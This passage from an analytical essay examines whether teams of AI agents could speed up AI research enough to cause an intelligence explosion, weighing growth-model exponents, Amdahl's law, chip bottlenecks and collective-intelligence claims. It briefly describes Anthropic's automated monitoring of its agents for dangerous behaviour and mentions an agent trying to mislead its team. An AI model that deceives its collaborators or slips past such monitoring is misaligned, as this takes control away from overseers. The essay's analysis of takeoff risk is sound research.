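The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If it were a share of researchers' time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because Claude takes time and people have to supervise it. The 30,000 agents presumably work on many unrelated jobs, so their number measures how much Anthropic uses agents, not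 how well a team of that size performs.

### Why 124 times the tokens brought 1.6 times the experiments

According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew by a factor of 124, while experiments per researcher grew by a factor of only 1.6. For several reasons, it would be wrong to calculate λ, the exponent that measures how well work divides among agents, from these numbers. The calculation would give ln 1.6 / ln 124, or about 0.1, far below the 0.5 to 0.7 that Ord estimates for swarms. At 0.1, even 10,000 agents would work only 2.5 times as fast as one.

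The tokens grew from a low starting point, and the researchers were already running experiments without them. If agents contributed almost nothing at first and an agent's hour is worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-days per human day means that total labour grew about fourfold, from 1 to 4.1, rather than 124-fold. The same formula would then give an exponent of about 0.33. This is only a rough illustration, since an agent's hour may be worth much less or more than a person's.

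Many of the tokens also went to work that doesn't increase the number of experiments. OpenAI's researchers use agents to write code, monitor training runs and solve technical problems. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This saves people time, but an agent that monitors a training run all night uses tokens without adding an experiment.

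Experiments need chips as well as labour. λ describes how much additional agents contribute when no other input is scarce. If a laboratory's chips are fully occupied, a thousand perfectly coordinated agents can't run more experiments of the same size than ten agents can.

An episode in August suggests that OpenAI's chips rarely sit idle. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. About 85% of the freed chips went to other models. OpenAI also says that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, so some of the rise in experiments may be due to more chips rather than to agents.

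Time can limit research even with unlimited chips. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But a single training run in their experiment took up to two hours, on models far smaller than frontier models. Ten experiments that each depend on the previous result could take most of a day, however many agents are available. Extra agents can shorten that time only by trying several possible next steps at once or by finding a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

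Human review slows things down too. At Anthropic, checking code has become the new bottleneck, as The Decoder reports in connection with Amdahl's law. This is a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a job. If a share s of the work stays as slow as before and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. If reviewing takes 20% of the time and agents make everything else ten times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of about 3.6. With infinitely fast agents it would still be only 5. In practice, reviewing may take longer than before, because agents produce more code to review.

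Laboratories can have models do some of the checking. Anthropic already does this when it monitors its own agents for dangerous behaviour. Its system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Whether this would work for research depends on whether models can judge it.

The return on OpenAI's tokens was still low. Naam uses the comparison to argue that a large increase in AI activity brings a much smaller increase in useful work, which seems right so far, at least if experiments are a fair measure of useful work. But the comparison doesn't show that agents coordinate badly. Wen and colleagues' problem would be a good one for measuring λ properly, with teams of several sizes and ample chips.

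### Noam Brown's estimate

OpenAI's Noam Brown thinks swarms of agents won't make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he hasn't ruled out a threefold speedup, according to Understanding AI. He also told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

By Amdahl's law, research can go three times as fast only if the steps that agents can't accelerate take up no more than a third of current research time. For it to go 100 times as fast, those steps must take up no more than 1%, and that has to include choosing what to study, waiting for training runs and checking the results. A threefold speedup seems possible with agents like today's if they keep getting better at long tasks. A hundredfold speedup would require agents with much better judgement than those Kirgis and colleagues tested, and experiments that finish much sooner.

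Brown's remark is an informed guess. Running three times as many experiments of the same size in a year would take three times as much computation, so agents alone would not produce a threefold speedup unless they also found ways to learn more from each experiment.

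## The argument that groups of agents can be smarter than their members

Noam Brown's threefold speedup is about agents doing today's research sooner. A more ambitious claim is that an organised group of agents could become more intelligent than any of its members. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science*, predict that the next leap in intelligence will come from societies of people and agents, and that the single godlike mind of science fiction may never exist. All three belong to a Google research team. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

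- Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not from better individual brains.
- Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, do better than other models because they simulate a debate between several voices.
- Good reasoning is therefore a social process, even inside one mind.
- Agents can now copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results.
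- The next leap will therefore come from organised societies of agents and people.

The historical examples are language, which let knowledge build up over generations, and later writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy the accounts served. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that meets a hard problem and starts a group to debate it. Members who get stuck start further groups, and each group dissolves once it solves its problem.

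History gives this argument only limited support. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of other animals, which suggests that better brains mattered a great deal before large societies existed. Since the invention of writing, people have had no way to redesign their brains, so most progress had to come from better tools and organisation. AI developers, however, can release a better model every few months, so we can't learn from human history whether better models or better tools and organisation bring faster progress when both are possible.

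### Voices inside a reasoning model

The evidence about simulated debate comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the essay. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models from the same two families. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each model's working and counted four kinds of behaviour: asking and answering a question, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

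After controlling for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart's to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. R1 also showed these behaviours more often on harder problems.

It is less clear that they amount to several voices. The study counts remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right" as conflict between perspectives, but one person checking a sum might write the same thing. To test whether Gemini could recognise separate speakers, the researchers removed the names from 1,196 human debates. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true number (0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't show whether Gemini would also find several voices in text from a single speaker.

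Kim, Lai and colleagues ran two further experiments to look for a cause. The first used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They found a feature in the model's internal activity that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the feature, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

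The gain is large, but it may have little to do with conversation in general. A randomly chosen conversational feature helped only about 4 points more than a randomly chosen feature of another kind. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, but the researchers' statistical analysis attributes only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar behaviors and leaves the rest unexplained.

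In the second experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its reasoning began to include questions to itself and arguments with itself. Before this reward-based training, they also trained some models on written dialogues and others on single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of the reward-based training, the dialogue group had reached about 38% accuracy and the single-voice group 28%. With a second small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. This is the best evidence that the dialogue form helps, because both groups had seen correct answers to the same problems. The researchers acknowledge that the models were small and the tasks simple.

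R1's inner debate is not always productive. Marjanović and Patel (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that the model keeps returning to versions of a problem it has already explored, and that reasoning past a certain point can make its answers worse.

Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. They ran causal tests only on the small models, and their evidence for R1 and QwQ-32B is statistical. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't follow that several agents will outperform one. A model that can produce a useful debate in its own reasoning may gain less from debating copies of itself. That would fit the experiments in which a single agent matched or beat a team on the same budget.

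### What "smarter" means

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways in which a system could surpass people:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

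AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* uses companies to show how far a group can exceed its members' abilities. A company can design every part of a smartphone, which no employee could do alone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity.

Evans and colleagues predict a collective superintelligence. In a weak sense, groups are already smarter than their members, since any large company can do things its employees can't do alone. The claim is much stronger if it means that a group could have an idea that none of its members would have had, however long they worked. The experiment on R1 doesn't test this stronger claim.

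*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, questions whether groups have any special advantage. If a group can solve a problem by dividing it up, then a single mind that runs correspondingly faster should be able to do at least as well, without having to communicate. Groups benefit from varied approaches, but one fast mind could try those approaches in turn. This argument is good in principle, but in practice a laboratory that can start 10,000 copies of a model can't make one copy run 10,000 times as fast. A group may therefore be the only way to use that much computation quickly.

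Bostrom also separates what a system can do directly from what it can do by building another system. He thinks each of the three forms could eventually produce the other two. For AI self-improvement, this indirect ability matters more than whether the group itself has brilliant ideas. A large group of average researchers might never think of general relativity, but it could still run the experiments that lead to a more capable model.

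### Why copies may not be enough

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo, argues that major discoveries will need teams of AI systems that think differently. It relies on a mathematical result from 2004, in which Lu Hong and Scott Page showed that a varied group can be expected to do better than a group of the best individuals on a sufficiently hard problem. Each member improves a solution until its own methods find nothing better, and a member with different methods can then continue. The best individuals tend to use similar methods, so they stop at similar points. The result assumes that every member can tell which of two solutions is better, so it applies much better to research with a reliable score than to open-ended research.

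Singer and Garzino Demo also argue that variety keeps unpopular ideas alive. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers came to blame excess acid. A few kept working on bacteria and were eventually proved right. A varied group can also let some members take risks while others check the evidence, and it is hard for one researcher to do both at once.

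They admit that current systems don't provide much of this variety. Many leading models contain components called "experts", but a developer trains these together towards a single objective, so they share blind spots. Asking a model to criticise its own answer doesn't solve the problem either. If its training data left out a fact about a chemical reaction, the model will usually still lack that fact when it checks its answer.

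The two arguments for groups therefore conflict. Evans and colleagues treat the voices inside R1 as a small society, but by Singer and Garzino Demo's standard they are one model talking to itself. Yet Singer and Garzino Demo also say that prompting copies of a model to reason from different perspectives, such as an economist's and a political theorist's, adds a useful form of diversity. Both views can be partly right, because a prompt can change which parts of its knowledge a model uses but can't supply knowledge the model never acquired.

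Using models from several companies may add little variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made very similar errors on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. By the formula for effective team size, any number of such models would be equivalent to fewer than 1.4 independent forecasters.

That figure overstates the problem, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two sensible forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, their errors are identical, although neither has made a mistake. Some correlation is therefore unavoidable. But the paper's suggested causes are plausible: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and the same basic architecture. All three would affect a team built from today's leading models.

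### When groups do worse

A group can also waste the knowledge it has. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member could have done alone, even when they were told who the expert was. The agents looked for a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, especially in larger teams. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) describes how agreement in a debate can make a subtle error look more credible if no agent can spot it.

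Human societies have two advantages that a swarm of AI agents lacks at the start. People have decades of separate experience, while copies of a model begin with the same training. People also inherit institutions that earlier generations tested and corrected, though these can be slow to develop. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a shop can respond to a thief as fast as one employee can move, but only because the company had spent months or years working out its procedures.

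Petter Holme's blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and colleagues, adds that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. He suggests that the two might now roughly cancel out, in which case agents trained on human knowledge would face the same barrier as people. His evidence is that science yields less per unit of effort than it used to.

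That evidence is hard to interpret. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Another, who worked on graphene, says the problems themselves got harder. The early experiments were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable one was "insanely hard". Better institutions for agents would help a lot if the first commenter is right and much less if the second is.

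Agents do have some advantages over human groups. They can share memories, and a developer can easily copy a skilled agent, whereas a human expert has to teach each new colleague. Singer and Garzino Demo add that disagreement between AI systems doesn't cause the personal friction that makes varied human teams difficult to run. New institutions for agents could also develop faster than human ones. Cursor tried new rules for its swarm in runs lasting hours, while a change to a legal system can take decades to assess.

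Copies of one model can also gather different information as they work. In the packing puzzle, three copies reached their best solution by extending one another's ideas. But doing different work can't remove a blind spot that they all have from training.

Perfect sharing also has a drawback, because agents that immediately receive all of one another's findings may all follow the first promising result, much as most ulcer researchers and Wang and colleagues' team of 100 agents did. Singer and Garzino Demo instead recommend semi-independent groups that publish finished results for others to check.

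Developers could also train for variety directly. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest using different data, architectures and objectives, and rewarding models for successful ideas that differ from the rest. This would be expensive if it meant training several frontier models instead of one. Training could also teach agents to defer to experts, but *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that agents' tendency to compromise protects a team from a member trying to mislead it. A team whose agents defer too readily would lose that protection.

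### The case for a slower takeoff

A 2023 argument also assumes that progress depends on scaffolds, but its conclusion is more cautious. Because a language model learns by predicting human writing, its abilities should approach those of the writers. Progress therefore shouldn't continue far beyond human level at the pace seen from GPT-2 to GPT-4. To go further, developers need scaffolding or fine-tuning (additional training for particular tasks). If these methods improve AI more slowly than the original trend did, AI could take several years of very rapid change, rather than weeks or months, to far surpass people.

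The argument allows that scaffolding and fine-tuning could keep improving models without a fixed limit. A model might use a scaffold to think for longer and produce better answers, which would then serve as training data for the next model. By a rough estimate at 2023 prices, each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. Even this "slow, boring" route might eventually bring centuries' worth of progress in reasoning within a year. Lee and colleagues have since run two small cycles of much the same process, with modest gains.

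The assumption about speed is the weak step, because depending on scaffolds doesn't by itself make progress slower. Developers can change a scaffold much faster than they can train a new model. Fine-tuning has also changed since 2023, and developers now train reasoning models on whether their answers are correct, a reward that isn't capped at the level of the best human writer. Progress might still slow down when it moves from one method to another, but showing that would require comparing how fast each method improves AI and how soon its gains run out.

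The *Science* essay doesn't establish how fast intelligence will grow either. Evans and colleagues include language and writing among the earlier social leaps, and both took many generations to transform human life. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" and say that the explosion has already begun. By "explosion" they mean a change in what kind of thing is intelligent, which need not involve AI progress that keeps accelerating.

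The two arguments are therefore compatible, because societies of agents could produce the next leap in intelligence but take many years to do so. Neither argument shows that a group would get better at improving itself faster than improvements became harder to find. Adding agents would also stop helping if the group reached what the economist Phil Trammell describes as a ceiling on how much research can usefully run in parallel.

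## Growth models of automated AI research

In economists' growth models, whether a group of agents can improve itself faster than improvements become harder to find depends on how two exponents compare. One of them, λ, measures how well work divides among many researchers, so the quality of orchestration affects the answer.

### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and let N be the number of researchers, human or AI. In the simplest model,

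growth rate of A = c × N^λ × A^(−δ)

where c is a constant. The growth rate is proportional, so at a steady rate software doubles at regular intervals. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers raise the growth rate by 52%. The difficulty exponent δ works in the opposite direction. If δ is 0.5, the same researchers achieve a growth rate 29% lower each time software doubles, because they have already found the easier improvements. To keep up the pace, the field needs about 78% more researchers for every doubling.

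Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as good lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, N is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − δ)

where k is another constant. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than δ, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/δ exceeds 1.

In a hypothetical example, the first doubling of software takes six months, λ is 0.6 and δ is 0.5, so r = λ/δ = 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 45 months instead of the 60 needed at a steady pace, and by then the growth rate has doubled. If λ is only 0.4 for teams of AI agents, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Ten doublings then take 84 months, and the growth rate halves over that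 time.

Replacing human researchers with AI also produces a jump in the growth rate that doesn't depend on r. If the equivalent of a million AI researchers takes over from a thousand people, the growth rate rises 63-fold at a λ of 0.6 and 16-fold at 0.4. In the slower example, software would then have to improve a trillionfold before growth fell back to its old rate, and physical limits would probably stop the improvement long before that. With a λ of 0.4 and a δ of 0.8, growth would return to its old rate after a thousandfold improvement.

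An r below 1 therefore rules out continued acceleration, but not several years of progress in one year. The size of that jump depends on whether λ stays constant as the number of researchers grows from a thousand to a million, and no experiment with agents has come near those numbers.

### Reading r from history

History can supply r without separate values for λ and δ. If software improves at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows, the extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty. This requires

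r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses this approach. It estimates that language models' efficiency doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between an eight-month estimate for training, which leaves out scaffolds and prompts, and a 3.6-month estimate for the cost of running models, which also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

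Research effort is harder to measure. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, which they warn readers to treat with particular caution. They also think efficiency figures leave out a good deal of progress. Scaffolding and other methods that multiply the gains from better training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4. In an earlier report, Davidson estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware.

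They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made past software improvements while their supply of chips was growing quickly. Unlike fixed hardware, a growing supply of chips allows more and larger experiments and opens up new scales of computing, each with its own easy improvements to find.

Eth and Davidson put r near the upper end of the range if scaffolding and prompting can produce large gains, because developers can test them without large training runs. This is a good reason to expect scaffolds to matter more when chips are scarce. But a single better scaffold raises A only once, and scaffolding raises r only if developers keep finding further improvements.

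The report also considers the months it takes to train each new model. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut the training run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Training runs could keep getting shorter, so Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They think an explosion is at least decently likely after full automation, with software eventually doubling every few days. If progress slows down instead, they still expect about a year of progress at roughly today's overall pace, without any new chips.

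### Where the factor of 2.6 comes from

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of r, between 1.2 and 1.9. Its 22 authors include Eth and Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper calculates that, without other bottlenecks, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

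The calculation uses a λ of 1.40 and a δ of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take 17 months, and by then growth is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

According to Naam, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6. He correctly converts their λ of 1.40, since 2^1.40 is 2.64, but that λ is hard to defend. A λ above 1 means that each additional researcher contributes more than the last, yet Chan and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that additional researchers face diminishing returns because they duplicate work and struggle to divide it.

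A λ of 1.40 also gives absurd results for large teams. It implies that 100 agents would work about 630 times as fast as one, whereas estimates for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol imply a factor of 10 to 25. Chan and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, because it can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and a model uses about 500,000 for a day of research. Even if the AI workforce were only a thousand times as large as the human one, the same λ would multiply the growth rate by almost 16,000, and software would double every 12 minutes.

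Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting their calculation from today's pace, without any jump. They acknowledge that the equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.

The value of λ comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill estimated the exponents for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and Chan and colleagues averaged the results. Ho and Whitfill had no direct measure of how much faster a larger group of researchers works. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. They had only an average rate of software progress, so they assumed the rate was constant.

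Such data constrain the ratio of the exponents much more tightly than either exponent alone. A λ of 0.6 with a δ of 0.43 gives the same r as Chan and colleagues' values and fits the same steady growth, but the difference between the exponents falls from 0.39 to 0.17, and a tenfold speedup takes about three years instead of a year and a half. More importantly, software would have to become about a million times better, rather than about 360 times, before progress was ten times as fast, and it might reach a physical limit first.

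The ratio r is also uncertain. Its 90% intervals in the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use ideas from other fields, which a count of language papers leaves out. They think research effort probably grew more slowly in academia than in the AI companies, in which case a broader count would raise r.

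A further problem is that the historical r describes human researchers. If δ stays the same after automation but AI teams divide work less well than people do, the new value is

r after automation = historical r × (λ of AI teams / λ of human researchers)

With a historical r of 1.39, progress accelerates only if λ for AI teams is at least 72% of λ for human teams. The estimates of λ for GPT-5.6 Sol are close to economists' estimates for human teams, which suggests that r would hardly change. But the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates come from far smaller groups than the equation requires, and they cover particular tasks, not the progress of a whole field.

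The estimates also rest on the assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. Ho and Whitfill's figures measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of copies depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Training a model half the size on half the data takes a quarter of the compute, while running it takes half. If all progress were of this kind, a fourfold gain in training efficiency would only double the workforce, which would halve r from 1.39 to about 0.7. Other improvements reduce the compute needed to run models without changing how they are trained, so Eth and Davidson expect training efficiency and running efficiency to grow at similar rates overall.

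Better training can instead produce smarter researchers. Chan and colleagues treat a smarter model as equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, but they call this assumption questionable. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case the true r would be higher.

### When chips or people remain scarce

Research also depends on the supply of chips for experiments, which Ho and Whitfill tried to account for in a second estimate based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model training tripled. Ho and Whitfill weight computing at about two thirds and labour at one third, based on how companies divide their research budgets. In logarithms, research inputs grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year,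 and software by 1.1. That makes r about 0.96, which is close to the threshold even before any allowance for fixed hardware.

If the supply of chips then stops growing, only labour, which makes up a third of the inputs, can increase, so r falls to a third of its value.

| Evidence | r while chips keep increasing | r on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency trends in several fields, with adjustments | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
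| Paper counts in three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing | about 0.96 | about 0.3 |

The last two rows of the table imply that automated research would not keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. This is a serious problem for the argument that it would, particularly because Chan and colleagues take their exponents from the same work but leave chips out of their equation. They discuss the problem separately and call the evidence mixed.

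But the correction may be too large. Budget shares reflect how much a company values a few more chips or people today, and may be a poor guide when labour is a thousand times as plentiful. Researchers might also get more from each experiment. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also check designs more carefully and stop failing runs earlier.

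More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If results from small models still predict results for large ones, the same chips can run more useful experiments. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they use up the compute saved, and the supply of chips remains a bottleneck.

This problem affects scaffold research less because testing a new scaffold only requires running an existing model. Those runs can be expensive, as they were for the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², but they cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run does.

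People can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people have to do the rest. If L is the amount of human labour, research capacity can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

even with unlimited computing. Here σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the limit is 100 times the capacity of the people alone. If AI learns to do 95%, the limit rises to 400 times. When σ is close to 0, every task is indispensable and the limits are only 10 and 20 times, the same as under Amdahl's law.

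So while research is only partly automated, extra copies of a model eventually add nothing, and the limit rises only if the model can do more kinds of task. A scaffold could raise the limit by letting a model take over work it couldn't do before, such as running an experiment from start to finish, but not by merely coordinating more agents.

### Trammell's ceiling

The growth equation puts no upper limit on speed, so with enough researchers, software could double in ten minutes, as in the calculation with a λ of 1.40. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no number of researchers could achieve this. He gives the example of a robot factory, which wouldn't become twice as productive in ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined the team, because they would have to identify, build and test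 improvements, probably over several rounds.

Trammell therefore adds parallelization technology to the model. This covers whatever researchers use to divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work, such as a simulator that can test many designs at once or a scaffold for a team of agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort researchers could supply and the effort current parallelization technology can absorb.

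The outcome after full automation depends on how fast this ceiling rises. The table below applies Trammell's three cases to a simplified version of the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.5. Each doubling of software then raises the available research effort by 52%, while the effort needed to keep the growth rate steady rises by 41%.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Change in the growth rate per doubling |
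|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as the available research effort | 52% or more | Up 7% |
| More slowly than that, but faster than improvements get harder | 45%, for example | Up about 3% |
| Only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty | 41% | None |

In the first case, the ceiling makes no difference. In the second, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. In the third, automation can make progress faster than today, but the speed then stays constant. If the ceiling rose by less than 41%, progress would slow even though r is 1.2.

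Better orchestration therefore helps determine how fast AI takes off. Under the ceiling, more agents add nothing until someone improves how they work together. Without the ceiling, a scaffold that helps them do so would raise λ or give productivity a one-time boost. Cursor's redesign of its swarm is a small example of such an improvement, and Trammell cites Anthropic's development of agent teams as another.

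However, orchestration can ease only some of the limits on automated research. It can help agents choose different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work, but it can't shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in order. Shortening a training run, for example, requires faster chips or better training methods. A developer also can't avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test.

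Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time rise in the ceiling, because AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. A growing workforce could still reach the new ceiling later, and research on raising it further faces the same constraints.

Historical data can't settle whether that will happen. Trammell thinks that in the past, a lack of researchers usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. If so, the data shows how progress responds to more researchers below the ceiling, but hardly anything about how fast the ceiling rises. A historical r below 1 would still be evidence against an explosion in his model, but an r above 1 would not be enough to predict one.

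He proposes an experiment on a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers would give the problem to larger and larger groups of agents and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. They could find the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work, then repeat the test with better scaffolds to see how much that size changes. If every group starts from the same program, researchers can distinguish the effect of duplicated work from the growing difficulty of later improvements.

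His paper on the model also suggests examining the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT. Different agents could have found these improvements at the same time if each works independently of the others, but researchers probably had to find them in order if each works only in combination with earlier ones.

The NanoGPT experiment would be well worth running, with enough chips for every group, because it would measure λ on a real problem in AI research. But NanoGPT is tiny, so its experiments take far less time than those on frontier models. If every test took a week, a team that could use 1,000 agents on NanoGPT might have useful parallel work for far fewer.

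A limit on speed also changes what an intelligence explosion would look like. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. This implies that software would become infinitely good on a particular date, which nobody expects to happen. Ord shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and stresses the importance of the generation time, which is how long one pass through the feedback loop takes.

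Suppose each generation takes at least a month but brings a larger gain than the last, such as a factor of 2, then 4, then 8. Software then improves faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. Ord considers such growth an important and neglected possibility. It would still be extremely fast, so a minimum generation time would change the shape of an explosion but not necessarily make it harmless. Self-improving scaffolds have a short generation time, but their gains per generation have so far been modest.

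### The argument from logarithmic returns

Naam is more sceptical. He interprets experiments on groups of agents as showing that the difficulty of the problems a group can solve rises at best with the logarithm of its size. He argues that such returns are too weak to sustain self-improvement if each further doubling of software takes a fixed percentage more research.

This part of the argument is correct. If a million agents become two million, the logarithm of their number rises by only 5%, but with a δ of 0.5, the research needed to maintain the growth rate rises by 41%. The gap widens as the number of agents grows. A smaller δ would only delay the slowdown, because any positive power of A eventually outgrows its logarithm.

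The weaker step is inferring research output from test scores. The growth equation depends on how much faster software improves when more agents work on it. Benchmark scores don't measure that, because a point has no fixed value in research. Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in agents. If a system that scores 10 points higher improves software twice as fast, research output grows as N^0.3, where N is the number of agents. If it improves software four times as fast, output grows as N^0.6. The same scores are therefore consistent with an r well below 1 or above 1.

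For the same reason, Naam is comparing different quantities when he sets the 2.6 that Chan and colleagues assume in their growth model, which concerns the speed of progress, against measurements of how hard a problem a group can solve. The assumed λ of 1.40 is still much too high, but the best evidence against it comes from timed comparisons of teams.

Naam makes a stronger case that some problems are beyond any number of today's agents. He expects parallel agents to be good at searching through possible settings for an AI system but much less useful for the conceptual breakthroughs that he thinks self-improvement will need to sustain itself. If he is right, research output would level off as the group grew, and λ would approach zero regardless of how points convert into progress. The research agents that gave up on good ideas after weak tests are some evidence for this view, but they worked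 alone or in small teams, so their results don't show what thousands of agents would miss.

### How strong the loop is today

The simplest model describes full automation, which no company has reached. When AI does only part of the research, better software increases only part of the workforce. If AI supplies a share s of the effective labour and people supply the rest, the condition for acceleration on fixed chips becomes

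s × r > 1

With an r of 1.39, AI's share of the labour (s) would have to exceed 72% for s × r to exceed 1. At a share of 25%, s × r is 0.35, about a third of the level needed. This assumes that AI and people can replace each other on any task. If people remain indispensable for some tasks, the feedback loop is weaker.

Naam tentatively estimates from published data that the self-improvement loop has a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. He adds that full automation would not remove the diminishing returns behind this result.

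Tom Cunningham and colleagues are more optimistic about the trend in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026). They ask when AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stopped growing. Citing this analysis, Chan and colleagues say the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but the newest systems are probably getting close.

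In both assessments, the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they differ on how far away that point is. Naam's estimate matters more if it already assumes something close to full automation, because the loop would then need higher returns to research, not just more AI labour. If it describes today's mixture of people and AI, further automation would close only part of the gap. Raising AI's share of the labour from a quarter to all of it would make the loop four times as strong, less than the five- to tenfold increase Naam thinks it needs.

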